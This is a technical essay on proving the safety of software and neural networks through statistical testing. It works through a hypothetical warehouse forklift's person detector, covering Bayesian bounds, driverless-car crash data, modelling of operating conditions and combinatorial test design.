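By the rule of three, 35,040 failure-free hours would support a claim of at most one failure in about 11,700 hours. That claim might be roughly true as an average over many years, but it would be useless to anyone relying on the program on a leap day. For the same reason, a thousand forklifts running for four months aren't always equivalent to one running for 342 years. If the four months were May to August, none of the forklifts would encounter a leap day or people in winter coats.

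Ladkin defended the method in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), replying that neither the examples nor the arguments of Daniels and Tudor meet the constraints for modelling something as a Bernoulli process. The program with the counter carries information from one run to the next, so its runs aren't independent. The calendar program encounters a date in 2020 that was missing from its records, so the past and future profiles differ.

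Ladkin and Littlewood also argue that the rules are less restrictive than they seem. A program that measures how fast a temperature is rising has to remember earlier readings, but the whole series of readings can count as a single input if the program returns to a fixed starting state afterwards. Some protection systems in nuclear power stations do this after each demand. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, assessors have successfully applied the Bernoulli model to protection software in British nuclear power stations. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the model may suit a simple interlock with no memory. The forklift could come closer to meeting the rules by restarting its software at every shift and treating each encounter as one input, although some information, such as the date and the battery's condition, would survive a restart.

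The two sides are closer on practical use than on theory. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin considers a client who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in a SIL 3 function. By his table, 30 million would be enough for 95% confidence. But an operating system accumulates information while it runs, so an hour just after start-up isn't equivalent to an hour after weeks of use. The natural unit is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, and everything that enters the system during the run counts as one enormous input. Hardly any such input will occur twice, and the client would have to show that future runs will follow the same distribution. Ladkin concludes that this looks close to infeasible, although Annex D names operating systems as a particularly suitable use.

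The mathematical defence is sound, but it does not answer the practical objection. An assessor can reject the calendar program's 35,040 hours because they include no leap day, but only if the assessor thinks of leap days. The bound is only as reliable as the search for such differences between the test and later use. It is most convincing for a function with a short memory and a limited, describable range of inputs. The forklift's camera images do not have a limited range. Testing the network separately on a stored set of images would leave less of the software's memory to account for, but would make the profile harder to get right.

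Daniels and Tudor would rather use formal methods, supported by testing and simulation, and write better requirements. They cite a trial in which three people looked for 48 errors planted in designs for car software. One reviewed the designs by hand, one used an established tool, and one used a formal tool from D-RisQ, Tudor's company. All three found every planted error, and the person using the D-RisQ tool found one more and took 60% to 80% less time. This is evidence that formal tools are faster, but it doesn't show how often the corrected software would fail.

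### The limit for ultra-high reliability

A large fleet could accumulate the forklift's 3 million hours. For a critical system on a passenger aircraft, Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But demonstrating that the system meets the target would take three divided by the target, which is 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of operation for one aircraft.

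Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure:

| Units on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought a test of such expensive systems would rarely include more than ten units. Simulating the inputs faster than real time could shorten the test, but flight control software receives about ten or more inputs every second, so the test could not run much faster.

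Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, which combine an initial belief about the failure rate with the test results. They calculated that if an observer starts with almost no opinion and sees the software run for *t* hours without a failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without one. To believe that it will probably survive a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without a failure.

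One way around the problem that both papers discuss is reliability growth modelling, in which developers correct each fault that testing reveals and predict the reliability from the trend. The returns diminish quickly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Butler and Finelli extended the trend for another program, whose failure probability had fallen from 98% per input after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. By their calculation, developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

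Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Hardware engineers can make independence plausible with separate power supplies and enclosures, but programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together so much more often than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence. An experiment with better programs couldn't establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude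 that the versions were independent.

Past success with the same development method helps only modestly. If all *n* earlier products met their requirement, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the probability that the next one will too as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If eight out of eight earlier products met the requirement, the estimated probability that a new product will meet it is 90%. Even this estimate holds only if the new product is similar to the old ones and the old ones are known to have met the requirement.

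Neither paper rules out software this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that were out of service for no more than three minutes a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from the operation of many exchanges, not from a test beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini advise designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such an extreme claim. At the time, British nuclear guidelines allowed no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, and called for separate protection to provide the remaining reliability. The forklift's limit per encounter is ten times stricter than that, which is a reason to consider a second way of stopping it, such as a laser scanner with a simple distance threshold.

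Daniels and Tudor reply that aviation has coped without software failure rates. Its software standard, DO-178, deliberately omits them and sets objectives for development instead. After nearly 30 years, and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, investigators had not attributed the destruction of any passenger aircraft to such software failing to meet its requirements. This record is strong evidence for the standard, but it excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Developers can't write complete requirements for a trained network, so accidents of this kind may outnumber those caused by the network failing to meet its requirements.

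### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of encounters needed, if it is strong enough. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that is required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours but has only a thousand failure-free hours of testing. In one case that just meets the requirement, the observer already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, and the thousand hours raised it by only about four percentage points.

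Another weakness of an ordinary Bayesian calculation is that it needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and assessors seldom have grounds for such a detailed belief. They may choose a convenient distribution, which may influence the result more than the evidence does. Conservative Bayesian inference instead requires only a few statements that the assessor can defend, and finds the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

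Suppose reviews, proofs and earlier products justify a certain confidence, θ, that the forklift misses at most one person in a million, ten times better than its limit. The assessor makes no other claim. In the worst case, a good forklift misses exactly one in a million, because it is then least likely to pass the test. All the remaining probability, 1 − θ, belongs to a forklift that is only just worse than one in 100,000, because such a forklift is the hardest bad one to detect. After *n* encounters without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least

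θ × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ÷ [θ × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + (1 − θ) × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ]

that the forklift meets its limit. Setting this to 95% gives the length of the test:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

If the assessor starts with 90% confidence in the claim, the test shrinks from 300,000 encounters to 83,000, or from 342 years of driving to about 95. At 50%, the prior evidence saves nothing over the ordinary zero-failure bound, and at 95% the assessor is already confident enough to need no test. The table's results and the ordinary bound differ in meaning, because the table gives a degree of belief that the forklift is good enough, while the ordinary bound gives only the error rate of a procedure.

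The 90% is hard to justify. By the formula for past success, justifying it would take eight earlier forklift systems, all known to miss at most one person in a million. Showing this for one of them with 95% confidence would take about 3 million failure-free encounters, ten times the test the developers wanted to shorten. The developers would have to rely on long service records or on arguments about the design. For a very simple protection channel, an assessor might even argue that it is possibly perfect, meaning that it has some probability of containing no faults. This would be hard to argue for a network that recognises people.

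The same conservative approach can deal with doubts about the test. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation and derive bounds for failure-free tests without assuming independence. For the 20 employees walking in front of the forklift, this is better than assuming that their encounters are independent, but it can't supply the missing evidence about other people. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied a variant of conservative Bayesian inference to automated cars, whose developers face the same shortage of test evidence on a far larger scale.

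### Evidence from automated driving

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles.

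The requirement may also be much stricter than human performance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests one death in 10 billion miles as a likely safety target, about a hundred times better than the human rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles without a death.

Less severe crashes are much more common, so testing for them requires far less driving. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough. Large fleets have long since driven that far, but they have had injuries, so researchers now compare the fleets' crash counts with the number of crashes human drivers would have had.

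Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed paper. The taxis had covered that distance by the end of January 2025. They adjusted the human crash rates to match the cities and types of road where the taxis operated, since a national average would include rural highways. They found significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. Injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent.

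The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, with a 95% interval of 39% to 99%. The data therefore support the claim that the taxis had fewer of these crashes, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain. The study's researchers are mainly Waymo employees, although others can check the crash reports in a public federal database. The human crash rate is also uncertain because people don't report every minor crash to the police.

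Deaths alone were still too rare to compare over 56.7 million miles. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a driver no better than average would have a 54% chance of having none. The national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, but a more precise rate wouldn't change the conclusion much.

Software updates weaken the inference further. The 56.7 million miles span several years and different versions of the software, so the results describe the service's average performance over that period. They apply to the next version only if it is no worse than the earlier ones. Engineers can support this assumption by repeating old tests and simulating past crashes with the new software, but these checks can miss a new fault that appears only in rare situations.

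How often a company updates its software therefore affects what it can learn about any one version. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week. It would need about two weeks without an injury to show that a version was no worse than human drivers for injuries, and more than two and a half years without a death to show the same for deaths. If the company releases a new version every two months, each version covers about 17 million miles. That is enough to detect a large rise in injury crashes, but human drivers would be expected to have about 0.2 deaths over that distance at the national rate. Even if a new version doubled the death rate, it would most likely be replaced before any deaths occurred.

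## Statistical testing of trained networks

The forklift's developers can test its network on 300,000 encounters with people without driving for 342 years. If they have one recorded image from each encounter, a computer that processes 100 images a second can process them all in 50 minutes. Most of the work is collecting images that resemble those the forklift will see and labelling them correctly. The developers also have to decide how the result fits into functional safety, which treats random and systematic failures differently.

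### Random or systematic errors

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) treat a network's errors as random failures. They argue that machine learning fits a function to data, much as linear regression fits a line to points, and that a fitted function will sometimes give a wrong answer. They conclude that engineers should set aside part of the allowance for dangerous random failures to cover these wrong answers. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail on at most 10% of demands, and they allot 5 percentage points to the hardware and 5 to the algorithm.

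The algorithm in the example sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. In each group the measurement follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the algorithm labels everything above a threshold as "right". If mistaking a left object for a right one is dangerous, the probability of that error is the area under the left group's curve beyond the threshold. Braband and Schäbe estimate the curve's centre and width from a sample and use the unfavourable end of each confidence interval. They divide the 5 percentage points equally between the error itself and the chance that those confidence limits are wrong, which puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the left group's centre. They call the example academic because it assumes the true shape of both curves, which is unknown for images of people in a warehouse.

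Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI systems fail systematically, like other software. Methods designed for parts that break at random, such as failure mode and effects analysis, examine one component at a time and don't uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. She also considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures.

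Both positions are partly right. If the forklift's network misses a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey door, it will miss that image every time, and so will every other forklift with the same network. The error is systematic, as Khlaaf says. But as with ordinary software, the inputs arrive at random, so testers can still estimate a rate. Her claim of infeasibility therefore goes too far, as the estimates for British nuclear protection software show. The resulting figure still behaves differently from a hardware failure rate:

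| | Random failure of the processor | Miss by the network |
|---|---|---|
| The rate depends on | the component, heat and load | the people and scenes the forklift encounters |
| Installing an identical replacement | restores the function | changes nothing |
| Adding an identical second copy | helps, except against common causes | does not help, because both copies miss the same images |

The developers can therefore reserve part of the forklift's 1,000 FIT for the network, as long as they don't treat that part like hardware. If they gave it half, the network could miss at most one person in 200,000. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes a similar calculation, which uses a limit on the network's error rate to calculate the hazard rate. It suggests handling different operating conditions the way engineers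 handle a component whose failure rate varies with temperature. The comparison is apt, although engineers can measure temperature much more easily than the similarity between two warehouses.

Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, takes a middle position. It notes that many trained systems are deterministic, but that engineers still describe their performance statistically when the inputs, such as images, have many continuous dimensions. According to the clause, testing gives no hard upper limit on the error rate, but it can give a confidence interval if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. Its assessment has two steps, analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. These match two of Braband and Schäbe's three steps almost word for word, but the clause omits the other, which is to take part of the random-failure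 budget. It therefore supports estimating an error rate but does not specify where the estimate belongs in a SIL calculation.

### Bounds when the network makes mistakes

Suppose the network misses three people in 300,000 independent encounters. The estimated rate is one in 100,000, exactly the forklift's limit, but a considerably worse network could have had a lucky test. The 95% upper bound is the miss probability at which a test would produce three or fewer misses only 5% of the time. If *m* is the expected number of misses at that probability, then

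e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.05

The four terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one, two and three misses. The solution is *m* ≈ 7.75, and dividing by 300,000 gives a bound of about 2.6 in 100,000. With no misses, only the first term remains, and the bound is the familiar three divided by the number of encounters.

| Misses in 300,000 encounters | Estimate per 100,000 | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
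|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 13.6 |

The three misses don't prove that the network is too unreliable. To show that it meets the limit despite them, the developers would have had to plan for three misses before testing and run about 775,000 encounters.

Could the training images provide the evidence instead? Kaindl and Kramer hope to use generalisation bounds, which limit a network's true error rate by its error rate on the training data plus an allowance for the complexity of the model:

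true error ≤ training error + allowance

The inequality holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Ordinary allowances are useless for large networks, which can memorise their training images. Kaindl and Kramer point to newer bounds that rank networks in roughly the right order but still differ from the measured error by orders of magnitude. Such a bound might help developers choose between two networks, but it couldn't show that either misses fewer than one person in 100,000. Kaindl and Kramer present their proposal as a vision and report no experiment.

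### Many frames from few encounters

The developers may have far fewer encounters than images. Suppose they have 1,000 recordings and take 300 frames from each. That makes 300,000 frames, but if the network misses a person in one frame it will probably miss them in the next, because the clothes, the background and the light are almost the same. Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if frames from the same recording are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always give the same result. With *m* frames per recording, the frames are worth

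total frames ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones.

| Correlation within recordings | Independent frames that 300,000 frames are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 75,000 |
| 0.1 | 9,700 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

If the correlation between frames from the same recording were 0.5, a test with no misses would support a claim of at most about 150 misses in 100,000, instead of one. Longer recordings would hardly help. Even with 3,000 frames from each recording, the resulting three million frames would provide only as much information as about 2,000 independent frames. The developers need more recordings, of different people in different places.

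The formula describes the precision of an average, so combining it with a failure-free test is only approximate. The testers also can't measure the correlation between misses if they have seen hardly any. Counting each recording once is more cautious, and 1,000 recordings without a miss then support a claim that the miss rate is at most three in 1,000. Even this assumes that the recordings are independent, which they aren't if the same 20 employees appear in all of them.

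Testers have to score whole encounters rather than single images, because the same share of missed images can lead to very different numbers of missed people. Suppose the camera takes ten images of each person before it is too late to stop, and one detection is enough to apply the brake. If the network misses 10% of the images independently, it misses all ten in only one encounter in ten billion. If it instead misses either all ten images of a person or none, the same 10% means that it fails to detect one person in ten.

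### Wrong labels, reused tests and changed conditions

Labelling errors can hide misses. If the network misses the worker in grey overalls and the people labelling the images do too, the image is labelled as an empty aisle and the test counts the network's "no person" as correct. If this happens with one person in 10,000, the true miss rate is at least ten times the forklift's limit, even if the test records no misses. Rechecking labels only when the network disagrees with them makes this bias worse, because it removes false misses, such as an empty aisle labelled as containing a person, but leaves the hidden ones. A laser scanner recording alongside the camera could reveal people whom neither the labellers nor the network detected.

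TR 5469 states that developers can't prepare enough labels to test every outcome, and suggests using a different version of the system to supply the expected answers. It warns that a version trained on the same data will probably not reveal missing scenarios.

Testing many networks on the same test set also raises the risk of accepting one that exceeds the limit. Suppose developers train 20 networks, all with miss rates just over the limit, and install whichever completes 300,000 encounters without a miss. Each network has a 5% chance of passing. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 64%. Networks trained for the same task tend to fail on the same images, so the actual chance is between 5% and 64%. The developers can keep the total risk below 5% by allowing each network only a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly, which takes 599,000 encounters instead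 of 300,000.

This correction no longer works if the developers look at the missed images and add them to the training data, because the next network may recognise those particular images without getting any better at similar ones. The developers need a final test set that they have never seen and use only once. Strictly speaking, they need a new one for each retrained network.

Even without retraining, the installed network may differ from the tested one. Developers often convert a network to a less precise number format so that it runs faster on the machine's chip. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of standard 24029-3, recommends statistical tests of whether such a change pushes the network past its thresholds. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to run the final test on the converted network.

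The draft also gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. If it recognises one sex better than the other, this difference in users alone changes its overall performance. The draft requires operators to collect representative data regularly and retest against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is high. For the forklift, such checks would reveal only a large deterioration, because a monthly sample of 3,000 encounters without a miss rules out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above one in 1,000.

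### Wiesbrock's model of the operating conditions

A test set can have correct labels and independent images and still contain the wrong mixture of situations. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that distinguishes dogs from cats. The seller promises a German customer that it will be right 90% of the time. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 images:

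| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Mixture found in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

One tester would accept the program and the other would reject it, even though both ran the test correctly, because the accuracy depends on the mixture of animals as much as on the program.

Wiesbrock addresses this by writing the mixture down. The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur in the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) and their properties. For the forklift, the list might include a person's posture, their clothing and the lighting. Each combination of values, such as "crouching, dark clothes, dim light", forms a class, and together the classes cover every encounter. Ideally, the modeller divides the classes until the network is about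 equally likely to fail throughout each one. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible in practice and recommends as much detail as the modeller can manage.

Each class then receives a probability. If three in seven of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, the probability of a black dog is 1/7. Larger models have too many classes to assign probabilities one by one, since ten properties with four values each make more than a million classes. The modeller therefore enters the probabilities for each property separately and describes how the properties depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict rules, such as that it doesn't snow in warm weather. Others are tendencies, such as the rise and fall of the temperature over the day. An algorithm calculates a probability for every combination, keeping the probabilities entered for each property and following the dependencies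 as closely as those probabilities allow.

Suppose 30% of the forklift's encounters happen at night, 40% happen in dim light, and the modeller states that nights tend to be dim and days bright. The closest match is:

| | Bright | Dim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Night | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

If the modeller had treated time and lighting as independent, only 12% of the encounters would have been at night in dim light. Another setting, which Wiesbrock calls noise, weakens the dependency by moving some night encounters into bright light and an equal number of day encounters into dim light. The totals for day, night, bright light and dim light stay the same.

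To produce a test, a program draws classes at random according to their probabilities and then picks exact values within each class. In Wiesbrock's main example, which concerns automatic trains, "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, and the program might choose 87 km/h. A simulator can turn the result into images. Combinatorial testing, which covers many combinations of properties with few tests, would include about as many black dogs as yellowish ones, regardless of how common each is, so the failure rate it produces has no direct meaning for the customer.

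### When to stop

Wiesbrock gives two formulas for the number of test cases. The simpler one uses the observed miss rate *p̂* and the margin of error *d* that the testers will accept:

n ≥ (z ÷ d)² × p̂

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It requires a reasonable number of misses. For three misses in 300,000, the interval behind it ends at about 2.1 in 100,000, whereas an exact two-sided interval ends at about 2.9. With no misses, *p̂* is zero and the formula asks for no tests at all, so it can't decide when to stop a test of a very reliable network.

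The other formula takes both possible mistakes into account. If *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the rate that the developers expect, then

n ≥ (z₁ × √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² ÷ (p₀ − p)²

where *z*₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good network and *z*₂ on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. Wiesbrock suggests planning for a network twice as good as it needs to be. With the forklift's limit and a 5% risk of each mistake, the formula gives about 3.15 million encounters, and the network passes if it misses at most 22 people. This is more than ten times as long as the failure-free test, but a network twice as good as the limit passes it about 95% of the time instead of 22%.

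A good average may also hide an unacceptable result for some people. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million and the detector meets the requirement, although it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires a separate test for each group, with the other properties distributed as they are within that group. Each group needs the full number of encounters, so testing the forklift for two groups takes 600,000 encounters if no failures occur.

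### Where the probabilities come from

Wiesbrock takes the probabilities from weather services, railway institutes, government statistics and general knowledge. Where no data exist, the model uses theoretical distributions or makes all values equally likely. The train example leaves out any dependence between moving objects, including drivers' usual slowing down before a level crossing. For a warehouse, there may be no published statistics, so the developers would have to watch people and count how many crouch. They couldn't use the network to count, because the total would omit the people it can't detect.

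An error in these figures matters more when the network's performance varies more between classes. The overall miss rate is the average of the classes' miss rates, weighted by each class's share of encounters. If every class had the same miss rate, wrong shares would make no difference. In the dogs-and-cats example, overestimating the share of dogs by five percentage points lowers the accuracy by only half a point, which hardly matters when the promised accuracy is 90%.

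The forklift's limit is much less forgiving. Suppose its network misses one crouching person in 1,000 and one other person in a million:

| Share of people who crouch | Overall misses per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 2% | 2.1 |

If the developers watch 1,000 encounters and see five people crouch, they will estimate the share at 0.5% and conclude that the network is within the limit. However, the 95% confidence interval for that share extends to about 1.2%, at which the network would exceed the limit. Running more tests with the 0.5% figure would narrow the confidence interval for the network's result without correcting any error in the share, because the calculation treats the share as exact.

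Situations missing from the model are a greater problem, since the program will never draw them. If one person in 50,000 is lying on the floor, and neither the model nor the training data include anyone lying down, the network could miss every such person. That would add two misses per 100,000 encounters, twice the forklift's limit, and no number of tests drawn from the model would reveal it. To show that the forklift meets its limit, the developers need evidence that situations outside the model make up less than one encounter in 100,000, or that the network detects people reliably in them.

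Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the real mixture is better than none, and cites earlier experiments on a simple example in which rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial ones. That is a good reason to prefer such a model when choosing tests, but it doesn't make the result accurate to one in 100,000. The method has not yet produced a published failure rate for a real network. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary railway model to generate scenes for an object detector, and Wiesbrock says the next step is a detailed trial on a concrete AI system. Wiesbrock also discusses a method that divides the inputs by the network's own output categories. It needs fewer tests, but assumes that the training and validation data are already complete and representative.

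Clause 10.2.5 of TR 5469 recommends including rare events with serious consequences in proportion to their risk instead of their actual frequency. This gives the developers more information about crouching people, but they have to reweight the results to match the real frequencies.

### Robustness and ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3, subtitled "Methodology for the use of statistical methods", covers robustness, which it defines as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. It distinguishes robustness from performance in typical conditions and doesn't set out how to estimate a network's failure rate in ordinary use. According to ISO/IEC's schedule, voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026. By June, ISO/IEC had registered a final draft for formal approval.

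One of the draft's methods compares the network's performance on normal data and on altered data, such as images with added noise. Another changes the inputs in a specific way and counts how often the network responds wrongly. In both cases the testers must choose and justify a threshold beforehand. The draft doesn't give numerical values for these thresholds or link them to SILs, so a network can meet its robustness threshold without meeting the forklift's limit.

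The draft's section on statistical reliability engineering is closer to the forklift's problem because it deals with very rare failures. Suppose random noise makes the network miss a particular person once in 100,000 tries. Estimating that rate by testing noise patterns one after another would take hundreds of thousands of tries. Multi-level splitting instead finds the tenth of the patterns that lower the network's score the most, generates more patterns like them, takes the worst tenth of those, and continues until the network misses the person. Five such stages give a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, from perhaps a few thousand patterns.

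This probability covers only noise in one image. To estimate a failure rate for the warehouse from such results, the developers would also need to know how often the forklift encounters similar scenes and how much noise its camera produces. If the network misses someone in the clean image, a low probability that noise will change its answer means that it will probably miss them in noisy versions too.

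## Building a structured testing campaign

Tests drawn from a model of the warehouse never include a person lying on the floor if the model leaves such people out. In a structured testing campaign, the testers instead work out how the forklift could hurt someone and stage those situations on purpose, however rare they are. The campaign has eight steps:

1. List the hazards.
2. Define the operational design domain.
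3. Choose the factors that could affect detection, such as lighting, and the values of each.
4. Combine the values into test conditions.
5. State the correct result of each test.
6. Run the tests in simulation, on a test track and in real operation.
7. Stop according to a rule set before the first test.
8. Investigate each failure, correct its cause and test again.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) makes risk the main guide to what to test. Testers rate each risk by its likelihood and severity, and choose tests for the most serious ones. The specification also adds two stages to ordinary software testing, usually after testing individual modules and before testing how the parts work together. For the forklift, testers would check the images and labels, then the network on its own, and then the network together with the brake.

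### Four criteria for the data

Clause 9.3.3 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, gives four criteria for training and test data. Applied to the forklift, they are:

| Criterion | Question for the forklift |
|---|---|
| (a) Hazards | Do the data include every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis? |
| (b) Variations | Do they include all reasonable variations of each situation? |
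| (c) Quantity and diversity | Are there enough different images of each variation? |
| (d) Stability | Does the network give the same answer to images that people would consider equivalent? |

A test set of ten thousand images of crouching workers meets the hazard criterion for crouching. It fails on variations if every image shows a bright aisle, and on diversity if the images show only the same three workers. The network fails on stability if it detects a worker but misses the same worker one step to the left.

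The clause doesn't specify how many images are enough. TR 5469 is guidance, not a mandatory standard, as the certification company Nemko notes, so the developers have to set and justify their own thresholds.

### Factors and values

The hazard analysis identifies the dangerous situations to test, and the operational design domain limits how they can vary. Suppose the forklift works in the aisles and at the open loading doors, but not in the yard. The tests should cover rain, fog and snow, which can blow in through the doors, but needn't cover lorries passing in the yard. The testers should also check how the forklift behaves at the edge of the domain, for example if someone sends it into the yard.

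One hazard is the forklift running into a worker near a loading door. The testers choose six factors for it:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Lighting | bright, dim, nearly dark, glare from the door |
| Weather at the door | dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Clothing | high-visibility vest, white coat, grey overalls, dark clothes, winter coat |
| Posture | upright, bending, crouching, lying |
| Distance | 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 metres |
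| Share of the body hidden | none, a quarter, half, three quarters |

Distance is continuous, so the testers have to pick a few distances to test. The most useful are close to the forklift's stopping distance. If the forklift needs just under 4 metres to stop, missing a worker at 4 metres is far more serious than missing one at 10 metres but detecting them at 8.

### Covering pairs and triples

The six factors have 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 combinations. If each took half an hour to stage on a test track, the campaign would need 3,200 hours. Combinatorial testing requires fewer tests because it covers every combination of values for any two or three factors, rather than for all six.

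There are 281 possible pairs of values, such as "dim and crouching" or "fog and 8 metres", and each test covers 15 of them. A test can include only one of the 25 pairs of clothing and distance, so covering all 281 pairs takes at least 25 tests.

Exactly 25 are enough. The testers number the values of each factor from 0 and run one test for each combination of clothing *a* and distance *b*. They choose the other values by calculating

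- lighting: a + b
- weather: a + 2b
- posture: a + 3b
- share hidden: a + 4b

and taking the remainder after division by 5. For clothing 2 and distance 3, lighting is 5, which leaves 0, or "bright". Weather is 8, which leaves 3, or "snow". These four factors have only the values 0 to 3, so a remainder of 4 lets the testers pick any value. The method works because the values of any two factors in the list determine *a* and *b*, so no pair can occur twice before every pair has occurred once.

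| Coverage target | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 26 | 5 |
| Every pair | 281 | 25 |
| Every triple | 1,616 | at least 100 |
| Everything | 6,400 | 6,400 |

Covering every triple takes at least 100 tests, because clothing, distance and any factor with four values have 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. A similar calculation with three starting numbers covers all the triples in 125 tests. The 25 pairwise tests cover fewer than a third of the triples, so they could easily leave out a crouching worker in grey overalls in dim light.

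Annex C of TR 5469 suggests three levels of data coverage, with stricter coverage for more demanding requirements. At the lowest level, the data include some examples for each major risk factor and for combinations of them. The middle level adds pairwise coverage for particularly relevant risks. At the highest level, developers can require coverage of combinations of three or more, depending on how severe the risk is. These levels do not correspond to SILs.

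Some pairs can't occur in reality, such as glare from a low sun and thick fog. When a test contains one, the testers have to change one of the two values rather than delete the test, because it may be the only one that covers another pair, such as fog and a winter coat. If the change removes a pair that no other test covers, they have to add a test for it.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two-way (pairwise) to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of software failures. That figure may not apply to neural networks, because a failure in ordinary software often depends on a few conditions in the code, whereas a network calculates each answer from thousands of pixels.

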